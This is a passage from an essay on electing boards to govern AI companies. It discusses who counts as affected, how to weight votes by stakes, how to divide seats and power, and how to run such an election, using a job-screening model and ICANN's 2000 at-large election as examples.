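The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who buys a candy bar instead of saving a drowning swimmer. The purchase leaves the swimmer where he was, yet it seems odd to say that it didn't affect him. Similarly, a company that decides not to train its model in Swahili leaves Swahili speakers where they were. If missed benefits count as effects, Swahili speakers have a claim on the company, and so does nearly anyone else it could have helped.

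### Limits by degree and kind

A definition of "affected" that includes everyone is of little use for drawing up an electoral roll. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* makes this criticism of Goodin's expansive reading, accepting that it is the only coherent one but arguing that it cannot serve the principle's original purpose. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, identify two questions on which a theorist could narrow the principle: how likely the effect must be (actual, probable or merely possible), and whether any interest counts or only especially significant ones.

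In *The Principle of Affected Interests*, Fung (2013) thinks Goodin dismissed actual effects too quickly. Two neighbouring towns that don't affect each other can each govern themselves. If one builds power plants that send toxins into the other, the second town's residents gain a claim to influence the first town's decisions. The right electorate depends on what the towns decide, but they can redraw it as the effects change. In Fung's version, a person should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect her important interests. He applies this to companies as well as governments.

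His version suits an elected board rather well, because it covers an organisation's decisions over time. Directors serve for a term, and an election authority could revise the roll before each election using evidence about whom the company's models had affected. It could do this without identifying the thousand applicants who would lose an interview, as long as the model regularly helps decide whether people like them get one.

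The political theorist Frederick Whelan objected that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Fung accepts this implication and points out that people already take part in school councils, unions and local boards as well as national elections. For a company, revising the roll at each election would take administrative work, but it would not make elections impossible.

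Warren limits standing to people whose self-determination or self-development is affected, which means roughly their ability to govern their own lives and develop their capacities. The greater the effect, the stronger their claim. Finding work affects both interests, so job applicants qualify. A speculator in an employer's shares does not, even if he stands to lose more money than any applicant. ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review* illustrates the point with a bet. If Sherlock bets £500 that Mary will accept John's proposal, her answer affects Sherlock, but he gains no right to influence it.

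Either limit would shrink the electorate from nearly everyone to groups whose size someone could estimate. Both also give a good deal of power to whoever decides which interests are important. The company should not make that decision, because it could exclude troublesome voters by calling the effects on them minor.

### Why one rule may not fit every decision

In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) doubts that any general principle can settle who gets a say. She separates the question of who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should decide. Her main example is a university department choosing an assistant professor. The whole department might vote, or a committee might choose, perhaps with outside experts. A department-wide vote gives more people a sense of ownership but may end in stalemate if members are divided. The best method depends on the department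 and on what serves teaching and research.

Nobody would give job candidates a vote on whom to hire, although the choice affects them most. Valentini concludes that affected interests are mainly a guide to how people should decide, and an imperfect one. The selectors should treat candidates professionally and fairly but should not otherwise weigh their interests, because the purpose of hiring is to find the best person.

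The all-subjected principle faces similar counterexamples. You may use force to keep a stranger out of your home without giving him a say, and a teacher may set an exam without letting her pupils vote on it.

Valentini also compares two votes in 2016 that she could not take part in as an Italian living in Britain. She thought the American presidential election mattered more to her than the Brexit referendum, but exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. The size of the effect cannot explain this. She gives two other reasons: Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, and the referendum threatened to change the terms on which they had moved there.

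Her hiring example is a reason to limit what a board elected by applicants at the screening company can do, more than a reason to deny them votes. A candidate who voted on her own appointment would vote for herself, but applicants electing a board would be choosing who sets general rules, such as whether a year of chemotherapy should count against someone. Citizens already do something similar when they elect the legislators who write discrimination law. The board should have no power over individual hires, and it should leave employers free to look for the best person.

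There is a separate argument for reserving equal power for a company's employees. Outsiders can take part in an AI company's decisions by helping its staff research and design a system, joining an oversight body inside the company, or controlling the company through a democratic state. Like an oversight body, an elected board would sit inside the company, but its power would come from people outside the company.

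Four considerations bear on who should share that power equally:

- whether the company's decisions affect a person's interests
- whether she has enough in common with the other participants to look beyond her own advantage (theorists call this solidarity)
- whether she is subject to the company's authority
- whether including her would improve the decisions or teach the participants something

Employees have a strong claim on all four grounds. They share a workplace culture, they take orders and may lose their jobs if they refuse, and they know the systems. The patient clearly has affected interests, but her claim on the other three grounds is weaker. On this view, the company may reasonably consult her but give her less power than its staff. The more urgent reform would be workplace democracy, which would give employees who raise ethical concerns more power against managers who put profit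 first.

The argument supports a role for employees better than it supports excluding everyone else. Its criteria are sharing a culture and taking orders, which favour insiders because employees meet them by working at the company. OpenAI's employees also own part of the company, which gives them a financial reason to favour quick releases. Even in a democratic workplace, employees might agree unanimously to release a profitable but harmful model, and only people outside the company could stop them.

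### Why affected people might deserve a vote

A person affected by a company's decision might need legal protection, or compensation or consultation from the company, rather than a vote. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) rejects three usual explanations of why being affected should earn inclusion (protecting interests, self-government and welfare). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, American pollution causes acid rain in Canada, and Canada can negotiate for less pollution or for compensation. If the negotiation is fair and effective, Canadians have a say without voting in American elections.

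*Defining the demos* (2012) focuses on what decision-makers may do to others rather than on who decides. If a group may not injure outsiders, it need not give them votes unless the injury is unavoidable. For the screening company, this would mean a strict law against unfair rejection and no votes for applicants.

Such a law would help, but it would miss much of the harm. The thousand interviews in the example average one per employer, a difference few employers would notice. A rejected applicant doesn't know whether the break in her work history counted against her, so she can hardly sue or claim compensation. Consultation might reveal the pattern, but the company could ignore it. Elections would let applicants replace directors who ignored the pattern, without each having to prove her own loss.

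*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) examines the broader case for letting affected people, rather than experts in ethics, decide which standards an AI system should follow. Both approaches face reasonable disagreement about values. Proof that certain standards were right would justify imposing them. Without it, supporters of democracy hope that giving people a fair share in the decision can justify the result.

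Some of the reasons given for democratic decisions are instrumental: the decisions would turn out better. People may know their own interests better than experts do, and experts have biases. A disabled applicant knows why she stopped working for a year, whereas an ethicist or an engineer may have to guess. But people sometimes vote against their own interests, so supporters have to show that democratic decisions would be better in the case at hand.

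Another instrumental argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently chooses the correct one with probability $p$. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right about 99.9 percent of the time. If $p$ is 0.45, the majority of 1,001 is wrong about 99.9 percent of the time.

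The theorem is weak support for an elected board. It assumes that voters judge independently, but voters who read the same misleading story about hiring software will make the same mistake. Versions with looser assumptions exist, but supporters would have to show that those assumptions hold for AI. The theorem also requires a correct answer. There may be one about whether breaks in a work history predict poor performance, but perhaps not about how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Experts could also use the theorem by voting among themselves, as Steingrüber and Baum note.

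The non-instrumental reasons concern wrongs that don't depend on results. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising one is that a company might coerce people through its model. Their example is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat because its developers disapprove. A user who can switch to another assistant or go to the shop is no more coerced than a customer at a vegan supermarket. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, the developers have restricted the user's freedom.

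Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this reason alone establishes the case for democracy. Letting people choose among differently aligned models would prevent the coercion, even if experts wrote the standards for each model. Experts might also justify their standards with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as choosing the option that scores best across rival moral theories, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true. Democratic procedures also rest on values that some people reject, and the standards everyone can agree on may be too minimal to guide a model. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing any one AI system from becoming unavoidable.

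Their discussion concerns users, but the lack of an alternative is often a stronger argument for giving a vote to people who don't use the model. An employer can buy different screening software, but an applicant cannot choose what the employer uses. A patient can avoid her doctor's chatbot only by finding another doctor, and she may not know about the chatbot. This may not be coercion, since nobody is threatening the applicant, but Valentini points out that drastically reducing a person's options can also damage her autonomy, though in a different way. The case for a vote is therefore strongest when a model seriously affects people who cannot avoid it and cannot easily prove the harm.

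### The rules applied to job screening

The choice of rule makes a large difference at the screening company.

| Rule for inclusion | 1,000 employers | 90,000 other applicants | 10,000 disabled applicants | 500 data labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any possible effect | Included | Included | Included | Included, since the board might change their work |
| Regular or deep effects on important interests | Probably included | Included | Included | Included only for effects on their working lives |
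| Subjection to the company's authority | Excluded; they can end the contract | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Affinity | Perhaps, through trade associations | Mostly excluded; they compete with one another | Perhaps, through disability organisations | Probably included |

The strict all-subjected principle would leave the election to the labellers and the rest of the staff, although the model's outputs barely affect their interests. The labellers' claim to representation comes from their pay, their conditions and the guidelines they must follow, rather than from the model's effects on them, as it does for job applicants. A separate seat for workers would recognise that claim, and the board would want to hear what the labellers know about how the company turns judgements into training data.

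Employers have a real interest in finding good staff, but they already have influence as paying customers. It is also unclear who would vote on an employer's behalf, since a firm's owner, personnel manager and existing staff could all want different things from the model.

Fung's rule, limited to effects of the model's outputs, gives the most sensible electorate here, which is both groups of applicants and probably the employers. If the labellers also voted and everyone had one vote, applicants without a disability would have about 89 percent of the 101,500 votes, disabled applicants 10 percent, employers 1 percent and labellers half a percent. The largest group stands to lose a thousand interviews on the question of work histories and could outvote everyone else, which is the main reason to consider weighting votes by stakes. But it might not vote as a bloc, since many people without a disability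 have also taken time off, for example to care for children.

A roll of last year's applicants would also leave out next year's applicants, who will face the rules the new board makes, and people who never applied because they expected the software to reject them. Disability organisations and jobseekers' groups could help find both, but they would have to show that those people wanted them as representatives.

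### A general assistant, and people who cannot vote

It is harder to decide who counts as affected by a general assistant such as a chatbot, because the same model may help with both homework and a medical diagnosis. Its users are the easiest group to find, since most have accounts, but many have rather weak claims. Someone who uses it to polish emails, for example, can switch to a competitor. A user who depends on it for legal advice or company has more at stake, and Valentini's point about broken terms may strengthen that user's claim if the company suddenly changes how the model behaves.

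Non-users can have stronger claims than most users. For example, a patient's health may depend on an answer that a chatbot gives her doctor and that she never sees. If the company enrols only account holders, she is excluded even though her doctor can vote. Enrolling her requires some way to prove that she is eligible, which is difficult if nobody told her about the chatbot.

Foreigners qualify under the same tests as anyone else, since an AI's wrong answer about a drug does as much harm in Nairobi as in Ohio. Valentini thinks it would be disastrous to let everyone affected by an American presidential election vote in it, because the state system could not accommodate such a wide vote. That objection is much weaker against a company, which can enrol foreign voters without changing any borders. A board created by Congress would be more likely to have an American electorate. Other governments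 could then negotiate for their citizens, as Canada can over acid rain, but a small country might have little to bargain with.

Children are among the people with the most at stake, especially if they learn from the assistant or confide in it. *Defining the demos* argues that only agents can have a vote, and that not everyone with interests is an agent. This excludes infants but does not clearly exclude teenagers, and Austria has let 16-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007. Parents could cast an extra vote on behalf of younger children, which would work tolerably well for questions about schoolwork but badly for deciding what the model should tell a child who is afraid of a parent. An independent children's advocate with a seat on the board would represent children better on such questions, particularly if required to consult them and publish what they said.

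Some adults with severe cognitive disabilities also cannot vote without help. They should first have a supporter who explains the choices and helps them express their own preferences. If that is impossible, a guardian or an advocate without ties to the company could represent their interests.

Future people cannot express a preference. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (Arrhenius, 2015) describes a "presentist bias" in elections, because only people alive now vote while later generations bear many of the burdens. The bias matters more for a decision that nobody could reverse, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to copy, than for a rule about email style, which may change with the next model within months.

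An appointed guardian could speak for future people, and governments have tried this. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot veto them. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006 and then left the post empty. Future people cannot vote out a parliament that does this or dismiss a guardian who misjudges what they would want. A guardian on an AI company's board should therefore probably have the power to delay irreversible decisions and demand published reasons, rather than a large block of votes.

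## Dividing votes and seats among people with unequal stakes

At the job-screening company, equal votes would let applicants without a disability keep the rule that marks people down for gaps in their work history. Dropping the rule would double a disabled applicant's chance of an interview and lower any other applicant's chance by only about one percentage point.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, object to equal votes when people have unequal stakes, and propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is the difference a decision makes to her interests, which include much more than money. Strong feelings about the decision don't count as a stake. Because everyone with a stake gets some power and no one else does, the proposal also determines who belongs in the electorate.

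Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, give the simplest formula for the weight of person $i$'s vote:

$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is her stake, and the sum covers everyone affected. They illustrate it with three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters greatly to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals lose two to one if votes are equal but pass if votes are weighted, which gives each person the result that matters most to her.

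Unequal weights are already normal in companies, where shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that every election gives a weight of zero to people outside the electorate. They accept equal votes in national elections because citizens have roughly similar stakes in a government's decisions taken as a whole. Equal votes can also reflect stakes indirectly, since people with little to lose often don't vote. At the screening company, these differences in turnout would rarely be large enough to make up for unequal stakes. If every disabled applicant voted, they would win only if fewer than about 11 percent of the other applicants voted against them.

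### From stakes to seats

A board has few seats, so dividing them involves rounding. Under the largest remainder method, an election authority calculates each group's exact share of the seats, gives it the whole number, and awards the leftover seats to the groups with the largest fractions. With nine seats and equal votes, the exact shares are 7.98 for other applicants, 0.89 for disabled applicants, 0.09 for employers and 0.04 for data labellers. The other applicants get seven seats outright, and they and the disabled applicants each get one of the two leftover seats. The final result is eight seats for other applicants, one for disabled applicants, and none for employers or data labellers.

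Now suppose the authority rates each person's stake, setting the stake of an applicant without a disability at 1. The ratings below are invented to show the calculation.

| Group | Voters | Stake per person | Total stake | Exact share of nine seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Other applicants | 90,000 | 1 | 90,000 | 5.00 | 5 |
| Disabled applicants | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 2.78 | 3 |
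| Data labellers | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.11 | 0 |

Disabled applicants gain two seats, and the other applicants keep a majority. There is now one seat for every 18,000 other applicants, one for about every 3,300 disabled applicants, and one for every 1,000 employers. The labellers still have no seat because there are so few of them, even though each has four times the stake of an ordinary applicant.

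Fixed constituency seats, which the founding rules reserve for particular groups, avoid the need to measure stakes. Each of the four groups might have two seats, with an independent chair in the ninth seat. Employers and labellers, who make up under 2 percent of the voters, would then hold four of the nine seats, and a labeller's vote would count 180 times as much as an ordinary applicant's. The division of seats also depends heavily on how the drafters list the groups. If they listed large and small employers separately, employers would have twice as many seats.

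A compromise is to give each group one seat and divide the remaining five by stakes. Disabled applicants would then have two seats, other applicants four, employers two and labellers one, so no group would have a majority.

In *On the democratic weights of nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) studied how much weight each group's delegate needs for every individual to have equal influence. If people's preferences are independent of one another, the weights should be proportional to the square root of each group's size. The older argument for this rule is that one voter's chance of deciding a close result within her group falls only with the square root of the group's size, so delegates of large groups need less than proportional weight. For the screening company, the rule would give the other applicants six seats, disabled applicants two and employers one.

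But Kurz and colleagues also found that when preferences divide along group lines, the weights should move quickly from this rule towards a version of simple proportionality. Applicants' interests do divide that way over work histories, so equal influence would again leave disabled applicants with few seats. Any case for giving them more seats must therefore rest on their larger stakes.

### Why three seats may carry no power

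A person's share of the votes can differ sharply from their power to change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a voter with one vote facing three others with two votes each. Any two of the others have a majority of the seven votes, so the single vote never changes the result.

Similarly, on the board with seats divided five, three and one, the other applicants' five directors win every decision that needs a simple majority if each group's directors vote as a bloc. Three seats give the disabled applicants more chances to speak than one seat did, but no more power to change a result.

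The **Banzhaf index** measures this kind of power. It is based on every combination of groups with enough votes to pass a motion. A group is critical to a combination if the motion would fail when that group left. A group's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all groups.

Suppose a motion needs six votes. Three combinations can pass it: other applicants with disabled applicants (eight votes), other applicants with employers (six), and all three groups together (nine). The other applicants are critical in every combination, because the motion would fail without them. Disabled applicants are critical only in the first and employers only in the second, because when all three groups vote together, either of these two could leave without changing the result. Of the five critical positions, the other applicants therefore hold three,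 and disabled applicants and employers hold one each.

| Votes needed | Other applicants (5 seats) | Disabled applicants (3 seats) | Employers (1 seat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 7 or 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a threshold of six, the employers' one seat carries as much voting power as the disabled applicants' three, but with a threshold of seven it carries none. Which threshold the drafters choose can matter more than how they divide the seats. On the compromise board, a simple majority rule gives the other applicants half the power and each remaining group a sixth, so the labellers' one seat also carries as much power as the disabled applicants' two.

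Power itself cannot be divided in proportion to the groups' stakes, which are 56, 31 and 12 percent of the total. With three blocs and any threshold above half, only the four patterns in the table are possible, whichever group has the larger share, and none matches these percentages. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make the same point about two voters, who can only share power equally or leave it all to one of them. They therefore apply proportionality to voting weights, which are easier to adjust, and note that the difference between weight and power matters little in large electorates.

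The index is also limited as a forecast because it treats every alliance as equally likely, whereas disabled applicants and employers might rarely agree. It also assumes that each group's directors vote as a bloc. If all nine directors voted independently, each would have a ninth of the power, and the three whom disabled applicants elected would together have a third. Directors who judge each motion for themselves may therefore help a minority more than an extra seat would.

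### What a veto would change

A veto would give disabled applicants power however many seats they had. If the board decided by simple majority but also needed their consent, the disabled applicants and the other applicants would each have half the power on the Banzhaf index, and the employers would have none.

But a veto can only stop a change. The software already marks applicants down for breaks in their work history, and the board has to pass a motion to end that. Disabled applicants and employers have only four votes between them, so the other applicants can defeat the motion without a veto. A veto would help disabled applicants only if the board's rules expired unless the board renewed them. Disabled applicants could then block renewal of the rule on work histories, but they could also block renewal of rules that other groups need.

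*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes vetoes for stakeholder groups over high-risk uses of language models, but its appendix describes something weaker. An affected community could petition for an independent review, a committee would have to reconsider the decision, and the company would have to show that it had reduced the risk. If the groups still disagreed, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities would prevail. This might work well when one community faces a company, but it doesn't settle a dispute between two groups of applicants who are both directly affected and who each want protection from the rule the other prefers.

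A much more demanding rule would require consent from everyone affected. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, starts from the principle that nobody should be bound by a commitment she did not authorise. In the formal version, a decision is authorised if

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i c_i}{\sum_i s_i} \ge \theta$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if person $i$ consents and 0 if she doesn't, and $\theta$ is the share of all stakes that must consent. The axiom itself sets $\theta$ at 1. Everyone with any stake then has a veto, and a larger stake adds nothing to it. At the screening company, one refusal among 101,500 people would block a decision. So would one missing reply, since Farzulla does not count silence as consent.

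Farzulla treats lower thresholds as practical relaxations of the axiom. With $\theta$ at one half, the other applicants could authorise a decision alone, because they have 56 percent of the stakes. At 60 percent, they would need some support from another group. The rule is a moral principle, and there is little evidence about how it would work in practice. Farzulla's companion simulations did not measure consent. They tested a separate formula for predicting friction between software agents, which did worse than a simpler model.

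### Weights for a single decision

Seats fix a group's weight for a whole term, but its stake varies from one decision to the next. Employers may care a lot about the model's accuracy and very little about the labellers' working hours. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would therefore measure stakes separately for each pair of options. Averaging stakes across decisions would give people too little weight on the choices that matter most to them and too much on the rest.

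They support this with a theorem. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well person $i$'s interests fare under option $x$, and let $f$ be a function that counts a gain for more when it goes to someone worse off. In a vote between $x$ and $y$, her weight is

$$\left| f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y)) \right|$$

If everyone votes in her own interest, the option with the larger total of $f(I_i)$ always wins, because the votes for an option add up to what its supporters would gain from it and the votes against add up to what its opponents would lose. Since each option has a single total, majorities cannot prefer A to B, B to C and also C to A.

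In the dispute over work histories, the choice of $f$ can decide the vote. Ending the penalty would raise a disabled applicant's chance of an interview from 10 to 20 percent and lower another applicant's from about 21 to 20 percent. This example assumes that these chances measure everyone's interests, and it leaves out employers and labellers. If a percentage point counts the same for everyone, a disabled applicant's vote has nine times the weight of another applicant's, but there are nine times as many other applicants, so the vote is a tie. If $f$ is instead the square root, which gives moderate priority to people with lower chances, disabled applicants win by about 1,310 to 1,103.

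Whoever chose $f$ would therefore have decided the vote. Angell and Huseby object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal partly because it builds one view of justice into the voting weights before anyone has voted on that view. They also argue that worse-off people might use their extra votes badly. A poor voter might support a candidate whose policies make him poorer, and then receive even more weight at the next election.

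They also object, less convincingly, that the proposal could give a large stake to a badly off person whom the decision barely affects. But the theorem's formula normally gives very little weight to a person whose situation hardly changes, however badly off she is.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that an authority able to measure stakes this precisely could still need a vote, because a stake shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option she prefers. On the question of work histories, the interview figures show both. A vote would be more useful on a question such as whether the software should give applicants detailed reasons for a rejection, because some would welcome them and others would find them humiliating.

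### Who measures the stakes

An independent election authority could estimate some stakes from hiring records, but it would need to know who is disabled and why each person stopped working, information that many applicants hide from employers. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting the data for proportional weights might invade people's privacy too much.

Small changes in the estimates can have large effects. If the authority put a disabled applicant's stake at 7 instead of 5, disabled applicants would get four of the nine seats, other applicants four and employers one. Any two groups could then pass a motion by simple majority, so each group would have a third of the power. Other applicants would lose only one seat but two-thirds of their power. Employers could achieve the same split of power by persuading the authority that their stake was 40 instead of 20. Every group would have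 a strong reason to exaggerate its stake, and the best-organised group would probably do so most successfully.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia's formula would reward exaggeration even more. They weight seven groups, including technical experts, industry and affected communities, to produce a score for how seriously an AI system threatens democracy. Each group $k$ first receives a number $u_k$, which rises with its expertise and with the system's impact on it. Its weight is then

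$$w_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The multiplier on impact can be as high as 2, and the highest values are reserved for affected communities. If impact scores ran from 0 to 1, a community that raised its score from 0.5 to 1 would multiply its weight relative to every other group by about 2.7. If weight were simply proportional to impact, doubling its claimed stake would only double that relative weight. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that their method may overlook strategic manipulation and that they have no clear way to identify a community's legitimate representatives. Their list of groups also differs between the main text, which includes international partners, and the appendix, which has regulators instead.

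Farzulla handles uncertain stakes by repeating the calculation with every plausible estimate. Suppose that only the other applicants support a decision and that it needs half of all stakes. The decision passes with 63 percent if a disabled applicant's stake is 3, but fails with 47 percent if it is 8. Farzulla would report such a result as unresolved. A board could do the same and require a larger majority whenever the outcome depended on a disputed estimate.

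The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would avoid official estimates of people's stakes by giving each person the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect her. A disabled applicant could put most of hers into the screening company's election and little into a chatbot company's. Angell and Huseby reject this as an ideal, because someone with a great deal at stake in several decisions would have less voting power to use in each. They allow that it might be a reasonable compromise where stakes are hard to measure. A single company could not set up such a scheme alone, because it would need a system shared across companies.

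Different harms may not fit on one scale. An employer loses money on a bad hire, an applicant may spend a year out of work, and a labeller may have to read distressing material every day. Farzulla warns that a measure based on money can miss dignity, rights and irreversible harm, and suggests reporting stakes separately when they can't be compared. This is an argument for reserved seats on an elected board, since they at least don't require anyone to decide how many lost contracts equal a year of unemployment.

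Measuring stakes in money could also restore the influence of wealth that an elected board is meant to reduce. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum is not always a large stake, since a billionaire may have less at stake in one investment than a poor community has in land central to its way of life. An employer's stake of 20 would therefore have to be justified by how much the outcome matters to the employer, not just by the size of its payroll. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also count the ability to leave as a form of power. Employers can take their business elsewhere, which is a reason to give them fewer votes than their stakes alone would suggest.

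Some choices should not be put to a vote, whatever the total stakes. With enough applicants, tiny gains for most of them could outweigh a serious wrong to a few. Farzulla would therefore exclude options that violate protected rights before counting any votes. The board could then decide how to treat gaps in a work history, but it could not vote to reject disabled people outright.

### Unequal votes and equal respect

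The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny object that unequal votes would damage equal relations between citizens. An applicant who learns that her neighbour's vote counts five times as much as hers might reasonably feel that the company considers her less important.

Bengtson (2020) argues in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* that people can relate as equals even when their votes have different weights, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just. Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further and consider equal votes disrespectful when people with little at stake can overrule those with a lot at stake.

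John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, which ranks citizens by their supposed judgement. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, and experts can influence a decision by persuading voters. The expertise term in Sahoo and Chhawacharia's formula is open to the same objection. Weighting by stakes avoids it because the weights depend on people's circumstances, so the applicant with a weight of one today could have a weight of five after a serious illness.

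Having an equal say may also matter less than having enough of one. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, distinguish the view that everyone should have an equal say from the view that everyone should have enough say. If the labellers have no seat, they have too little say on either view. One guaranteed seat might give them enough, even though it would give each labeller far more voting weight than an ordinary applicant has.

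The case for weighting votes is strongest at a company like this one, whose few important decisions repeatedly affect the same people. A company that makes a general assistant affects people in many more ways. Someone with little at stake in the assistant's medical answers may depend on its legal advice, so stakes across a whole term are probably harder to measure and more even, as they are in national politics. For its board, equal votes for most seats and a few reserved seats for groups with unusually large stakes would be easier to defend than a separate weight for every voter.

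## Running the election

However a company weights its votes, someone has to draw up a list of voters, stop people from voting twice, and tell voters who is standing. The closest precedent comes from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. In 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five of its 19 directors, one for each of five regions. Like an AI company, ICANN had no existing list of voters. The comparison is limited because the five directors could not outvote the other 14, and because ICANN's decisions mattered much less to most users than an AI system's medical answer or job rejection might.

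### Building the roll

An election authority can enrol people from existing records or wait for them to apply, as ICANN did. Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could join for free, according to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*. The Carter Center usually monitors national elections, and one of its staff helped design this one and watched the count. ICANN set a minimum of 5,000 members for the election to go ahead and planned for about 20,000. By the deadline at the end of July, about 158,000 people had applied. The rush in the final days overloaded the server, and a Carter Center statement on ICANN's website put the number who failed to register at "quite possibly in the thousands".

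ICANN mailed each applicant a PIN, which they had to enter online to activate their membership. By the September deadline, 76,183 people had activated their memberships, according to ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000). Only 34,035 voted, about one in five of those who had applied. Some applicants had lost interest, and others never received the PIN, perhaps because ICANN wrote every address in Latin characters.

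An applicant rejected by the screening software may not know that the software exists, so a voter roll that people must apply to join would miss many of the people the board is for. Enrolling people from existing records would work better. Each of the 1,000 employers already has its applicants' names and email addresses and could send them to an independent authority, which would remove the duplicates. The patient is harder to find because she has no account and her doctor may not have recorded that he used a chatbot. Her clinic could include her by enrolling all its patients.

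### Proving eligibility without exposing the voter

The authority has to check that each voter is a real person who has registered only once, and that the company's AI affects them. ICANN needed only the first check, and its check was weak. Because members of a household can share a postal address, someone with several email addresses could register several times. The Carter Center reported that people in Asia had apparently registered others in batches, and found it virtually impossible to assess the integrity of the voter list.

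To protect its members' privacy, ICANN would not give its membership list to election.com, the company that ran the ballot, so election.com's computers had to check each PIN with ICANN's through an encrypted exchange. In the first 12 hours of voting, a serious fault in this exchange gave some voters an error message. ICANN (2000) counted about 2,800 of these voters, of whom 2,685 came back and voted.

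Checking that someone was affected is more intrusive. Anyone who sees a roll of people whose doctors asked a chatbot about their symptoms learns that those people had symptoms. If the authority asks for medical records or rejection letters, people who want to keep them private will tend not to register, and they may well have the most at stake. If it asks for no proof, a company or a government can enrol as many friendly voters as it can find.

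Cryptography can ease this conflict. With a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s, the authority checks a person's evidence and then signs a voting token without seeing it. Her phone picks a random number $m$ as the token and another, $r$, to disguise it. It sends the authority $m r^{e}$, where $e$ is the authority's public key. The authority applies its private key $d$, which undoes $e$:

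$$(m\,r^{e})^{d} \equiv m^{d}\,r \pmod{n}$$

Here $n$ is a large public number used as the modulus for the arithmetic. The phone divides out $r$ and keeps $m^{d}$, a valid signature on the token. When she votes, she sends $m$ and $m^{d}$. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but the authority cannot match it to the disguised number it signed.

This hides which ballot is hers, but the authority still knows that she enrolled because it has seen her evidence. If each clinic or employer signed its own tokens, the evidence would stay there, but someone who had applied to ten employers could collect ten votes. The authority also could not cancel an anonymous token after discovering that the evidence was forged.

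Enrolling broad groups is simpler. If a clinic enrols every patient, anyone who reads the roll learns only that the people on it go to that clinic. The roll will include some voters whom the chatbot never affected, but that seems acceptable for most seats. Broad enrolment doesn't work for seats reserved for disabled applicants. For those seats, the authority could accept a voter's own declaration, as New Zealand does when voters of Māori descent enrol for the separate Māori seats in its parliament. But a false declaration would be tempting, because if stakes determined the seats, a voter at the screening company who lied could multiply the weight of her vote by more than five.

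The cost of an election depends mainly on the size of the electoral roll. Two Scottish health boards spent £773,256 on postal elections in 2010 for 403,139 registered electors, or about £1.90 each, according to the Scottish Government's *Health Board Elections and Alternative Pilots*. The boards did not check signatures, which would have added roughly £1 per elector. At £2.90 per elector, the screening company could hold an election for its 101,500 people for about £300,000, whereas an election with a roll of a billion people would cost £2.9 billion. Online voting would save most of the printing and postage costs, but a company could also face costs that the Scottish boards avoided, since they started with an up-to-date electoral register and printed their ballots only in English.

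### Nominating candidates and informing voters

A company that controls nominations can settle much of the result before anyone votes. ICANN's board appointed a committee that put 18 people on the ballot. Members could nominate others, but a draft rule would have required each of these candidates to get endorsements from 10 percent of the members in their region, and ICANN kept members' email addresses secret. After critics objected, ICANN lowered the requirement to 2 percent, with a minimum of 20 people, and capped each region's ballot at seven names. The change reduced the number of endorsements needed in Asia and the Pacific from about 3,800 to 768. Across the five regions, 161 people tried to get on the ballot through member endorsements.

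Karl Auerbach, whom ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) called "a fierce critic of ICANN", won the North American seat on ICANN's board. A committee chosen by an AI company would have little reason to nominate a similar critic of the company.

ICANN gave all candidates the same kind of web page and a forum for answering questions. The Carter Center's observer thought the debate was surprisingly serious but likely to bore the average user. Without parties to guide them, voters tended to look for a candidate from their own country. German media covered the election heavily, and Germans registered in much larger numbers than other Europeans. In Japan, a corporation and some government agencies apparently solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. ICANN's planners had worried about capture by businesses and single-issue groups, but had probably thought too little about capture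 by governments.

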